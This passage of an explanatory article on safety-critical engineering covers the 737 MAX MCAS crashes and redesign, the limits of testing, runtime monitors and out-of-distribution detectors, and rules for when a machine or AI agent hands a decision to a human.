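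Boeing also changed MCAS during development. It designed the system for high speeds, then extended it to low speeds, where the stabiliser has to move further to have the same effect. Boeing repeated its simulator assessment and kept the same rating, but the reviewers found that it had not consistently updated its safety documents. The FAA officials who assessed pilot training also lacked full information about MCAS because it had been removed from the draft crew manual.

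### What the crews faced

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 took off from Jakarta with its left angle-of-attack sensor reading about 20 degrees higher than the right. A repair shop had miscalibrated the sensor, and nobody had caught the error. As the nose lifted, the captain's control column began to shake, warning of a stall. The captain's and first officer's displays showed different speeds and altitudes.

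When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The crew trimmed it back up, and about five seconds later MCAS pushed it down again. They extended the flaps for almost two minutes, then retracted them. Over the next six minutes, MCAS activated more than 20 times. The crew countered it each time, but only partly in the last few. All 189 people on board died.

A different crew had met the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight and landed safely. They had help from an off-duty pilot riding in the cockpit, according to the Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design* (2019). Boeing had not told pilots that MCAS existed, but after the three discussed the problem, the captain cut the power to the stabiliser's motor. The FAA concluded from this flight that an average crew could diagnose the failure and handle it with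 existing procedures, although an average 737 crew has only two pilots. After the crash, the FAA ordered airlines to add details of the fault and the correct response to the flight manual, while Boeing worked on the software.

Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, four months after that order. Its left sensor read 59 degrees higher than the right, and the same warnings followed. This crew appears to have cut the power to the motor, as the procedure required, but the stabiliser was still pushing the nose down and they had to keep pulling on the column. Without the motor, pilots must turn a wheel by hand to move the stabiliser, which takes more force the faster the aircraft flies and the further it is out of trim. Boeing's engineering simulator did not reproduce that force. Flight data suggest that the power was back on about 32 seconds before impact. MCAS activated again,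 and all 157 people on board died.

### What the US safety board concluded

The NTSB concluded in September 2019 that Boeing's assumptions had not adequately accounted for how multiple warnings would affect pilots. It called for standard methods of testing such assumptions, and for cockpit systems that tell pilots which action matters most. It also asked the FAA, in one of its seven recommendations, to have the makers of all other US-certified airliners re-examine assessments that relied on pilots acting immediately and correctly. A joint study by the FAA and industry had already found in 2002 that existing ways of assessing human error were not "very satisfactory".

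The NTSB (2019) stressed that its report did not analyse the pilots' actions, which it left to the countries leading the investigations. The Indonesian investigators later found contributing causes in the airline and its crew as well as in Boeing's design.

Unintended MCAS activation was therefore a known hazard with the wrong rating. One faulty sensor both caused MCAS to push the nose down and set off warnings that made the problem hard to diagnose, so the failure also made pilots less able to correct it. A failure rated "major" may happen about once in 100,000 hours. If it is fatal whenever pilots don't correct it, they can fail to do so no more than once in 10,000 times before the limit for catastrophic failures is exceeded. Two of the three flights known to have had this fault crashed, which is far more than one in 10,000, though three flights are too few to give a reliable rate.

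### How the redesign changed the logic

The new software compares the two angle-of-attack sensors and disables MCAS if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. That threshold allows for normal differences but would have caught the faults on both accident flights. MCAS can now activate only once each time the angle of attack rises too high, and using the trim switches no longer resets it. The software also limits MCAS commands so that the pilots can control the aircraft with the column alone. The warning that the sensors disagree, which used to work only if the airline had bought an optional display, now works on every MAX.

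The comparison wouldn't help if both sensors were wrong by a similar amount, for example after the same calibration error. The other two limits would still help, because they restrict what MCAS can do whatever the cause. The FAA also required that safe flight no longer depend on how quickly a crew carries out an emergency procedure after a foreseeable stabiliser failure.

The second analysis found hazards that neither crash had revealed. One was an extremely unlikely flight-computer fault that would also have needed prompt pilot action, so Boeing added a monitor that detects and stops wrong stabiliser commands. Another was wiring that did not meet separation rules. The FAA spent more than 60,000 hours on its review. These findings suggest that a much closer review can find hazards that were missed, though few designs get one before an accident.

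### Hazards without a fault

The MAX crashes began with a broken sensor, but a car can cause harm even when every part works as designed. A low sun may blind a camera, or software may mistake a picture of a person on the back of a bus for a pedestrian and brake hard on a motorway. ISO 21448, an international car safety standard published in 2022, covers such dangers and sorts driving scenarios into four areas.

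| | Known to the engineers | Unknown to the engineers |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | They have considered the scenario, and the car copes | Nobody has considered it, but the car would cope |
| **Unsafe** | They know that the car could cause harm | Nobody knows that the car could cause harm |

For a known unsafe scenario, engineers can improve the sensors or software, or narrow the operational design domain. If a camera fails in low sun, they might add radar or stop the system from working in those conditions. They then test again to show that the scenario is now safe.

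Unknown unsafe scenarios are harder to deal with because engineers must first find them. They do this by driving on public roads, varying conditions at random in simulation, combining rare events and studying crashes. Once a scenario is known, somebody can fix the problem. In 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across the road away from a crossing, which its software had not been designed to expect.

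Nobody can count the scenarios left in the unknown area, but the discoveries give a clue to how often a car will meet one. A method named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing estimates the chance that the next event will be of a new kind:

chance of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once ÷ total events seen

If a test fleet has recorded 5,000 unusual events, and 50 kinds of event appeared only once, the chance that the next unusual event is a new kind is about 1%. This estimate assumes that future driving resembles the test driving. It also doesn't measure how dangerous a new kind of event would be, so a fleet that rarely encounters new kinds may still encounter a deadly one.

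### Why testing alone cannot show that a system is safe enough

Suppose a system has the same small probability p of failing in every hour, and that the hours are independent. The probability of running for n hours without a failure is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−pn). If a test of n hours produces no failures, engineers can rule out with 95% confidence any value of p that would make such a clean run less than 5% likely. The borderline value is where e^(−pn) = 0.05, which gives pn ≈ 3. So the test shows that

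p ≤ about 3/n

A thousand hours of operation without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below 3 per 1,000 hours. Showing that a system meets the much lower limits used in aviation takes far more failure-free hours.

| Limit per hour | Failure-free hours needed | One aircraft flying nonstop | 1,000 aircraft flying nonstop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-5 | 300,000 | 34 years | 12 days |
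| 10^-7 | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| 10^-9 | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 340 years |

A single failure during the test would raise the last requirement to about 4.7 billion hours. The hours also count only for the design that was flown, because any change to the software might introduce a new fault. The same arithmetic limits what driverless-car mileage can show.

Simulators can run many more hours, but they contain only the hazards somebody put in. Boeing could have repeated its original MCAS test any number of times without learning how pilots respond to several alarms at once.

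Redundancy reduces the testing needed if the computers can be assumed to fail independently. Two computers that each run for 100,000 hours without failing have a demonstrated failure rate of at most about 3 × 10^-5 per hour. Twenty test units could complete 100,000 hours in about seven months. If the two computers are independent, the probability that both fail in the same hour is below 10^-9. Showing by test alone that joint failures are that rare, without assuming independence, would again take billions of hours.

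The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing of a complex system may be impossible, because engineers cannot work out every state the system might enter. It therefore relies partly on "development assurance", a disciplined process for checking that the requirements are complete and correct and that the design meets them. The process is stricter when a failure would be more serious. It reduces the chance of a design error but does not produce a measured failure rate.

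### Two cases where past data misled

Even a large amount of data can mislead if it comes from conditions unlike those the system will face. Long-Term Capital Management, an American hedge fund, bet on price gaps between similar investments, such as newer and older government bonds. It expected the gaps to narrow, as they usually had. Each bet earned little, so the fund borrowed about $25 for every dollar of its own. It spread its money over many markets, assuming that its bets would not all lose money at the same time.

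In August 1998 Russia defaulted on part of its debt. Frightened investors moved into the safest assets, and price gaps widened in many markets at once. *Risk Management Lessons from Long-Term Capital Management* (Philippe Jorion, 2000) examines the hedge fund's losses. The fund had aimed for typical daily swings of about $45 million, or roughly $200 million over a month, but it lost about $1.7 billion in August alone. Under its kind of model, a loss that large would be practically impossible. In September, 14 banks and brokerages put about $3.6 billion into the fund to prevent a disorderly collapse.

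The FCA calls the fund's models the root of its failure. Jorion likewise blames its reliance on a short period of history and the concentration of its risks. But borrowing made the bad estimate disastrous, because the fund held investments worth 25 times its own money and a 4% fall in their value was enough to wipe that money out.

Epic, a large American supplier of hospital records software, built a model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, using data from three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it at the University of Michigan's hospital. Given one patient who developed sepsis and one who did not, the model gave the first a higher score 63% of the time, compared with 50% for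 guessing and the 76% to 83% Epic had reported. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model missed two-thirds of the sepsis patients while raising alerts during 18% of all hospital stays.

The change of hospital may explain the gap, but so may the Michigan team's different definition of when sepsis began. Epic released a revised version in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024) found that the original model did about as well as a coin toss when only scores from before doctors had begun to suspect sepsis were counted. The model's data included the tests and drugs that doctors had ordered, so some of its high scores probably reflected suspicions the doctors already had.

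## How a system can detect that its model no longer fits

Researchers learned how many patients Epic's sepsis model was missing only by comparing its scores with the patients' outcomes, because the scores alone did not show it. This was a silent failure, one that the system neither detects nor reports. Such failures are especially dangerous because nothing prompts a person or a backup system to step in.

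Designers try to catch when a system's model no longer fits by adding detectors, which are checks that run alongside the main system. A detector measures something, compares it with what would be normal if the model fitted, and raises an alarm when the difference is too large. It can miss a real problem or raise a false alarm. Making a detector more sensitive usually reduces misses but increases false alarms, so both rates are needed to judge how well it works.

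### Range checks and voting

The simplest detector tests whether a single sensor reading is physically possible. An airliner can't fly at 2,000 knots, so the system rejects a reading that high. A wrong but possible reading, such as 180 knots when the true speed is 250, passes the test.

Voting compares several sensors that measure the same thing. If two disagree, at least one is wrong, but the system can't determine which, so the redesigned 737 MAX software disables MCAS when its two sensors disagree. With three sensors, the system can outvote a faulty one. Given airspeeds of 251, 250 and 180 knots, it uses the middle value, 250, and drops the third sensor if its reading stays far from the others. If no readings agree, the automation may have to disconnect, as the autopilot of Air France Flight 447 did in 2009 when ice blocked the airspeed probes.

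Voting fails when most of the sensors are wrong in the same way. If ice makes two of three probes read 180 knots, the vote discards the only correct reading. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a review of robot safety, warns that redundant parts may share software, communication links, calibration or power. Adding a different kind of sensor helps more than adding another copy. An airspeed estimate from satellite positioning and forecast wind, for example, is less precise than a probe's reading but isn't affected by ice on the probes.

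### Checking the operating conditions

A monitor of the operational design domain compares measurements such as position, speed and rainfall with their stated limits and reports whether the system is still within the conditions it was designed for. The rules are simple enough for engineers to verify. But the monitor can check only conditions that the system measures, and it does not detect errors that occur inside the domain.

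In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) tested such a monitor on a program that finds the runway in camera images during landing. The domain required the aircraft to be within 3 nautical miles of the runway, at certain angles to it, in clear daylight. The monitor could check only the position and angles, because the data included no weather information. When the researchers added fog or blur to the images, the recorded position stayed the same, so the monitor could not detect the change.

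They also tried two other monitors. One rejected images whose properties, such as brightness or the amount of edges, were extreme compared with the training images. The other rejected an image if numbers inside the neural network fell outside the ranges recorded when the network was right. The runway program made an error on 20.2% of 2,212 test images without added fog or blur.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Correct results rejected |
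|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | 23% | 20% |
| Image properties | 20% | 19% |
| Numbers inside the network | 20% | 8% |
| All three together | 48% | 39% |

The monitors mostly caught different errors, so combining them helped, but together they still missed half the errors and rejected more than a third of the good results. Some of those rejections were intended, because a system should stop outside its domain even if its result might have been good. Dario and colleagues still consider the loss of availability too high for safety-critical use.

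Results from the image-property monitor also show how much detection depends on what is measured. The monitor rejected every image with heavy noise but caught only 16% of the errors on images with a medium blur that imitates frosted glass.

A learned model never covers all of its domain, so errors remain inside it. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a traffic-sign reader for European cars. A Chinese sign is outside the reader's domain, while a rare European sign is inside it, but the reader may have had too few pictures of that sign to learn from. It may also have failed to learn another European sign despite having enough pictures. A domain monitor would let both European signs through.

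### Comparing predictions with what happens

A system that predicts the effects of its actions can check those predictions by subtracting the predicted result from the measured one and raising an alarm if the difference, called the residual, is larger than normal noise. At 250 knots, tilting an aircraft's path up by one degree should produce a climb of about 440 feet per minute. If the autopilot raises the nose and the aircraft climbs at only 100 feet per minute, something is wrong. The check would reveal a lack of engine power even though the altitude-hold formula has no term for thrust.

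Comparing a model's predictions with sensor data can detect problems that nobody listed in advance, but only once they affect the data. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that loses track of an obstacle hidden from its sensors. Its model predicts a clear path, and the sensor data match that prediction until the obstacle comes into view, when it may be too late to stop.

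Researchers therefore judge these detectors partly by their delay. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) introduces nine kinds of anomaly into control tasks and measures how long each detector takes to respond. It also sets each detector to catch 95% of the anomalous readings and counts the false alarms. At that setting, a detector that guessed at random would also flag about 95% of normal readings.

Some predictions take weeks or months to check. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) tested an alarm that goes off when too many of a classifier's positive predictions turn out wrong. The alarm went off shortly after the classifier began to get worse when the true outcomes were available at once, but it never went off in the simulation's roughly 33 days when they arrived a month late. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, a review of 136 works, Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) note that true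 outcomes are often unavailable while a system is running. Operators therefore watch for changes in the inputs or the predictions instead.

### Scoring how unusual an input is

An out-of-distribution input is unlike the data used to train a model. An anomaly detector gives each input x a score A(x) for how unusual it is. If A(x) is above a threshold τ, the system rejects the input; otherwise, the model handles it. Raising τ rejects fewer good inputs but lets more unusual ones through.

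Dietterich's group first tried to make its 54-category insect classifier reject novel objects by discarding images when the classifier's confidence was low. With the threshold set so that the two error rates were equal, the program rejected more than 20% of the insects from its known categories and accepted more than 20% of the novel objects. In a later test, the group trained a separate anomaly detector on the letters A and B and used it to reject the rest of the alphabet. To miss fewer than 5% of the new letters, the detector had to reject half of the As and Bs.

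More recent detectors still have trouble with novel objects that resemble familiar ones. For *ICONIC-444*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) photographed more than 3.1 million small objects of 444 kinds with an industrial sorting machine. They trained networks that told apart types of almond, wheat and other foods with 93% to 96% accuracy, then tested 22 anomaly detectors on objects the networks had not learned. This table shows how many of those objects the detectors missed.

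| Detector and setting | Other foods | Non-food items, such as glass | Unrelated photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best detector, keeping 95% of good items | 36% | 20% | 0% |
| Best detector, keeping 99% of good items | 55% | 37% | 0% |
| Network's own confidence, keeping 95% | 69% | 61% | 57% |

In the almond-sorting task, the best detector failed to flag 58% of cigarette butts at the 95% setting. Larger networks had no clear advantage. Network confidence was a poor way to detect even photographs unrelated to food, because a network can assign high confidence to a wrong answer.

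### Disagreement among several models

A detector can give the same input to an ensemble, a group of models trained separately on the same task, and raise an alarm if their answers differ too much. The training data pushes the models towards the same answers on familiar cases but constrains them less on unfamiliar ones. For example, five models might estimate that a pedestrian is between 39 and 41 metres away, but their estimates for an unfamiliar vehicle might range from 15 to 80 metres.

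Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, used disagreement to look for changes that make a model less accurate, while ignoring harmless ones. Their method needed no true outcomes while running. They tested it on standard benchmarks and a large set of hospital data.

An ensemble, like a vote among sensors, can miss an error that all its members share. If the training data contains no examples of a person lying in the road, all five models may classify such a person as debris. Because the models agree, the detector raises no alarm.

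### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a model's answer into a set of answers that should include the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. It starts with cases whose answers people know and that the model did not train on. Each case gets a score for how badly the model did, such as one minus the probability it gave to the right answer. With n cases and an allowed error rate α, the threshold is the score at position

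(n + 1) × (1 − α), counting from the smallest and rounding up

With 99 cases and a 90% target, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If the threshold is 0.7, the set for a new case includes every answer the model gives a probability of at least 0.3. A set with several answers means the prediction is uncertain, and an empty set means no answer fits well.

The 90% rate holds however poor the model is, as long as the new cases come from the same source as the old ones. That condition fails when the model no longer fits. Eniolade (2026), in *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, built five kidney-disease models from the records of 400 patients at a hospital in India. On Indian patients held back for testing, the sets included the right answer 80% to 98% of the time. On 97 patients in Boston, the figure fell to between 21% and 25%.

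One of the five models gave a set with exactly one answer for every Boston patient, indicating no doubt, but was right for 24% of them. Calling every patient ill would have done equally well, because 24% had kidney disease. Another model gave an empty set for about half the patients, which at least would have warned a doctor. The test was small, and it was harsh because the Boston records lacked seven of the 24 inputs, which Eniolade filled in with typical values from India.

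A change in the data does not always do this much damage. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (Lee, 2026) examined eight supply-chain tasks before and after the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. The share of prediction sets that included the right answer fell by 77 percentage points on one task and by only 0.1 points on another. Standard tests for changed data flagged all eight tasks and did not predict which would fail. The largest falls were in models that relied heavily on a single input, though the share barely fell for one such model.

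### Detecting a change over time

A lasting change is easier to detect than a single odd input because the evidence builds up. Dietterich describes a standard method that compares the latest k inputs with the k before them. This method can take about k inputs to detect a change. If k is 50 and a camera records ten frames per second, the delay is about five seconds, which is fine for a dirty lens but too slow for a child running into the road.

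Another method, called CUSUM, dates from 1954 and keeps a running total:

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + latest score − c)

Here c is a little above the normal average score, so the total usually stays near zero. The alarm goes off when the total passes a limit h. Suppose the average score rises from 0 to 1, with c at 0.5 and h at 5. The total then grows by about 0.5 per reading, and the alarm goes off after about ten readings. Halving h halves the delay but causes more false alarms. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found the same trade-off in groups of learning programs. When the researchers changed the programs' goal, the programs' performance visibly changed, but the detector responded in only one of three runs, and very late.

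A monitor that runs for years has many chances to raise a false alarm. In *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026) limit the total risk of a false alarm with an imaginary gambler, who starts with one unit of money and bets that the scores have moved away from a reference set. If nothing has changed, the gambler can't expect to profit. The alarm goes off if the gambler reaches 100 units. If the reference set is representative, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitor runs.

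A lasting limit on false alarms adds a detection delay that grows with the logarithm of the time before the change. Going from 1,000 normal readings to a million roughly doubles that part of the delay. Liu and colleagues prove that no method with this kind of limit can avoid such growth. After 4,000 to 8,000 normal readings, their detector caught changes two to five times faster than earlier detectors did. But it tracks a single score, such as a classifier's confidence, and cannot detect a change that doesn't affect that score.

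An alarm also doesn't necessarily mean that the model has become worse. The monitor in *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) checks whether a model's stated probabilities still match what happens, and it may go off when they become more accurate. Someone has to inspect the data to find out whether the probabilities got better or worse.

### Asking a general model whether a scene makes sense

A scene can be misleading even when every object in it is familiar. A stop sign printed on a billboard looks like a stop sign, but a car should not brake for it. Researchers call this a semantic anomaly, and some, as in *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?* (2025), look for such cases with large vision-language models, which are trained on huge numbers of images and texts. *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a design in which the model turns recent video frames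 into a description of the scene, and the system checks that description against expectations, such as that the road ahead has no unexpected objects on it.

Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies*, used a vision-language model to judge a car's behaviour. The model used part of a clip to predict whether a driver should continue, slow down, stop or wait, then compared that answer with what the car did. On 235 computer-generated clips, this method caught 77% of the wrong actions and raised false alarms on 12% of the right ones. When the same model judged the whole clip in one step, it caught 54% of the wrong actions and raised false alarms on 7% of the right ones.

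The method was much better at noticing needless reactions than missed dangers. One variant caught 65 of 70 cases in which the car reacted to something harmless, but only 19 of 40 in which the car ignored a real hazard, such as a fire hose in use across the road. That variant took a median of 46.9 seconds per clip on a data-centre chip, and a car at 100 kilometres per hour travels 1.3 kilometres in that time. It could help engineers review recorded drives, but it is too slow to trigger emergency braking. The researchers chose the wording of their instructions using the same clips, so the method may do worse on new ones.

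### Why most alarms can be false

A detector with good error rates can still be wrong nearly every time it goes off. Suppose one case in 10,000 is truly novel, and a detector catches 95% of novel cases and raises false alarms on 5% of ordinary ones. In ten million cases, 1,000 are novel and it catches 950 of them. It also raises 499,950 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 527 is real. In general,

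share of alarms that are real = p × d ÷ (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the share of cases that are novel, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. For half the alarms to be real in this example, f would have to be about one in 10,500. That is far stricter than the 1% setting at which the best detector in the sorting test let through 55% of unfamiliar foods.

Requiring two detectors to agree helps if their errors are independent. With two detectors like this one, the false-alarm rate falls to 0.25% and about one alarm in 29 is real, though the share of novel cases they miss rises from 5% to almost 10%. Two detectors that use the same camera image are unlikely to make independent errors.

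In *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) ran five common detectors for 30 simulated days on census data that did not change. One widely used index raised an alarm on all 30 days when each day's batch had 50 records, but on fewer than two days when it had 200. Another detector raised almost no false alarms but missed nearly every real change in a second test. Engineers who get too many false alarms may start to ignore them or switch the monitor off. The number they can accept depends on what an alarm triggers, since a false alarm that slows a car slightly does much less harm than one that stops it on a motorway.

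### Which failures stay silent

Better detectors can reduce these errors only up to a point. A detector's output depends entirely on its measurements, so if a dangerous case and an ordinary case produce the same measurements, it must treat them the same way. When the measurements overlap only partly,

miss rate + false-alarm rate ≥ overlap

where the overlap is the share that the two ranges of measurements have in common, allowing for how often each value occurs. If it is 30%, any detector with 5% false alarms must miss at least 25% of the dangerous cases. Only a different measurement can lower that limit.

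Learning a detector from examples is harder still, because the training data doesn't include the novel cases. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) shows that this can be impossible even when novel and familiar inputs don't overlap. Fang and Li (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, also prove several impossibility results, but they identify practical situations where a detector can learn the task. A detector can work well for a limited range of novel inputs, but none works for every kind.

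Whether an unmodelled risk stays silent therefore depends on the measurements as well as the risk.

| What goes wrong | Detectable when | Silent when |
|---|---|---|
| A sensor fails | Its reading is impossible or differs from the others | Most of the sensors fail in the same way |
| The system leaves its domain | It measures the condition that changed | It has no sensor for that condition |
| The controls have an unusual effect | The effect differs from the prediction early enough | The difference appears too late to act on |
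| A new kind of object appears | It looks unlike the training data | It resembles something familiar |
| The model is wrong about a familiar input | Other models disagree | They have learned the same mistake |
| The right answer to the same input changes | True outcomes arrive quickly | They arrive late or never |

Several of these checks can fail to detect the slow descent that an old pressure setting causes. The displayed altitude stays within limits, a second altimeter on the same setting shows the same altitude, and the aircraft responds normally to its controls. A radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground by bouncing radio waves off it, could reveal the descent over flat ground because it does not depend on air pressure.

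## How to decide when to hand control to a human

Handing control to a person makes sense only if the person is likely to do better, and by enough to justify the interruption. This applies both when a detector has raised an alarm and when no alarm has gone off but the system is unsure.

### Chow's rule

The simplest version of this decision involves a machine that may decline to answer. C. K. Chow worked out the rule in 1957 for machines that read printed characters. Suppose the machine's best guess is wrong with probability p, a wrong answer costs L, and giving no answer costs R. Answering has an expected cost of p × L, so the machine should abstain when

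p > R ÷ L

If misreading a cheque costs a bank $50 on average and setting one aside costs $1, the machine should set aside any cheque it has more than a 2% chance of misreading.

Chow's rule treats whatever happens to the rejected cheque as a fixed cost. In practice somebody reads it, and that person makes mistakes too.

### The handover inequality

Let m be the machine's probability of error, h the human's, and C the cost of the handover itself, which includes the delay and the person's time. Keeping control has an expected cost of m × L, and handing over costs h × L + C. The machine should therefore hand over when

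m > h + C ÷ L

A handover is less worthwhile when the person has less time. Suppose an unhurried person gets 2% of such cases wrong, and the loss from a handover is 1% of the loss from an error. The machine should then hand over when its own chance of error is above 3%. If the person has to rush and gets 20% wrong, that threshold rises to 21%. A machine with a 10% chance of error should therefore hand over to the unhurried person but not to the hurried one, because handing over to the hurried person would roughly double the expected loss.

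*Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) gives a more general rule, in which the machine defers if its expected loss exceeds the expert's by more than a set amount. This also covers cases where human and machine mistakes do different amounts of harm.

The human's and the machine's error rates must both be for cases like the one at hand. A radiologist who misses 2% of fractures overall might miss 15% of the faint ones, which the machine is most likely to hand over. If the machine misses only 10% of faint fractures, it should keep those cases. But a person may have information the machine lacks, as when a pilot smells smoke, and may do far better in a case the machine cannot handle at all.

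### Learning to defer

To apply the inequality, a system needs an estimate of h for each case. A technique called learning to defer estimates h from records of an expert's past answers, and trains the machine and its handover rule together. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) sets out the standard version, which counts an error when the system keeps a case and gets it wrong, or defers a case and the expert gets it wrong. Training tries to minimise the total number of errors, which amounts to using the inequality with C set to zero.

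A neural network can learn when to hand a case to a human expert if it has one extra output, "defer", alongside its ordinary answers. For each example, training raises the score of the right answer, and also raises the score of "defer" if the expert got that example right. The trained system defers when "defer" scores at least as high as every answer. Training it to answer and defer at the same time lets a small model concentrate on the cases it will keep instead of those the expert will handle.

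The standard version assumes that the expert is equally good all day. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. Mou and colleagues' method lets the handover rule change over a work session and take account of the expert's recent results.

Researchers tested the method on small photographs, using simulated experts whose accuracy rose and fell like that of real people who had labelled such pictures. With an expert modelled on a person whose accuracy dropped sharply late in the session, the method raised the combined accuracy of human and machine from 90.4% to 93.7%. With another, the gain was only 0.9 percentage points. Results were similar when the researchers replayed the people's actual answers, although the smallest gain could have been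 due to chance.

Nearly all of the improvement came from patterns the system had learned in training. Feedback on the expert's current performance added at most 0.4 points when the expert behaved as before, and about 0.6 points in a test where one expert's accuracy temporarily dropped by 15 points. The system also receives an expert's results only on the cases it defers. If it stops deferring to a tired radiologist, it cannot detect that she has recovered, so Mou and colleagues suggest deferring occasionally just to check.

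These tests used different humans on the same task. The score for "defer" comes from a learned model, so an out-of-distribution input can make it wrong, just as it can make the network's other outputs wrong. No one has yet tried the method with working doctors.

### The time budget

A handover takes time, and all of its steps must fit in before the hazard:

detection + alert + takeover + manoeuvre ≤ time available

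A car travelling at 30 metres per second (108 kilometres per hour) that detects a stopped lorry 150 metres ahead would reach it in 5 seconds without braking. Braking lengthens that time, so the calculation is easier in metres. The times in this table are illustrative.

| Step | Time | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| The software confirms the hazard | 0.5 s | 15 m |
| The alert sounds and the driver notices it | 0.5 s | 15 m |
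| The driver looks up, understands and brakes | 1.5 s | 45 m |
| The car brakes to a stop at 6 m/s² | 5 s | 75 m |
| Total | 7.5 s | 150 m |

The driver has 1.5 seconds to look up, understand the scene and brake, which is very little for someone who has been reading. If the driver takes 3 seconds, the car hits the lorry at about 84 kilometres per hour. If the software brakes as soon as it confirms the hazard, the car stops with 60 metres to spare. In this situation, the car should brake on its own.

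Driving more slowly leaves much more time for a handover. At 20 metres per second, with the same 150 metres of warning, braking can start as late as 5.8 seconds after the hazard comes into range, compared with 2.5 seconds at the higher speed. A system whose confidence drops can therefore slow down first to give the person more time. Other handovers are much less urgent. For example, a car that has its exit on a map can prompt the driver to take over minutes ahead.

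A shortage of time raises h in the inequality. When there is no time to do anything useful, h is 100% and the threshold is above 100%, so a handover is not justified however bad the machine is. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* makes the related point that, for robots, human intervention gives limited protection when a problem comes to light too late or when operators lack the information or authority to act.

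### The machine's estimate of its own error

The hardest number to get right is m, because the system must estimate its own chance of error, usually with the same model that produced the decision. The estimate is therefore least reliable where the model is incomplete. One of Eniolade's kidney-disease models was wrong about most of the Boston patients but never reported low confidence, so a handover rule based on its confidence would never have referred a case to a doctor.

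Even a small gap can reverse the decision. Suppose a machine estimates its chance of error at 1%, which is correct as long as the situation fits its model. There is also a 5% chance that the situation lies outside the model, where the machine is wrong half the time. Then

true chance of error = 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 50% ≈ 3.5%

With a threshold of 3%, the machine should hand over. It keeps control because its own figure is still 1%.

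*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) describes the same weakness in language models. In its method, a small model keeps updating an estimate of whether it will finish a task successfully, and passes the task to a stronger model when that looks worthwhile. The paper proves a limit on the method's losses that depends on how closely these estimates match actual success. In simulations, the method failed when the estimates did not match.

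### Fixed triggers, caution and mandatory approval

A fixed trigger avoids the estimate. The system hands over control when a stated condition occurs, such as when it leaves its operational design domain or its sensors disagree, however confident it is. Engineers can test such a rule, and users can learn it. *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) argues that a system should get more freedom only when each of its safety requirements has a measurable signal, a response chosen in advance and a named owner for escalations. But a trigger covers only conditions that somebody listed and the system measures, and it also goes off in cases the system would have handled well.

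Another response is to keep the estimate but lower the threshold. In the example above, a machine with a threshold of 0.5% instead of 3% would have handed over control. This helps when the estimate is somewhat too low, but not when the machine is wrong and its estimate is close to zero.

A lower threshold also causes more needless handovers, each of which raises the expected loss. Suppose again that the human's error rate is 2% and that each handover adds a loss equal to 1% of the loss from an error. Handing over a case in which the machine's true chance of error is 1% raises the expected loss from 1% to 3% of the loss from an error. Handing over a case in which that chance is 30% lowers the expected loss from 30% to 3%. One justified handover therefore offsets about 13 needless ones. A detector for rare events can easily exceed that ratio, since it may raise hundreds of false alarms for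 each real one.

Mandatory approval makes the system stop for permission before certain kinds of action. The inequality shows why designers usually choose irreversible ones. Suppose a software agent is 90% sure which file its user wants to get rid of, and the user certainly knows. Interrupting the user to ask does 2 units of harm (C). If the agent deletes the file permanently, a mistake does 100 units of harm (L), so the threshold is 2 ÷ 100, or 2%. The agent's 10% chance of being wrong is above that, so it should ask. If it moves the file to a folder from which the user can restore it, a mistake does only 5 units of harm. The threshold is then 40%, and the agent should go ahead. When a mistake would be disastrous, C ÷ L is close to zero and asking a reliable person is worthwhile at almost any level of confidence, so the designer can ignore the agent's estimate.

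Designers can combine these methods. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a rule under which an agent turns to a human if its estimated chance of success is too low, if the action is on a list of irreversible ones, or if the cost exceeds a spending limit. Any one of these conditions is enough, so even a confident agent must turn to a human before permanently deleting something.

Such a list need not cause many interruptions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million actions by agents that use the company's Claude models and found that only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. However, Claude classified the actions, and some of them may have been simulated.

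### The price of attention

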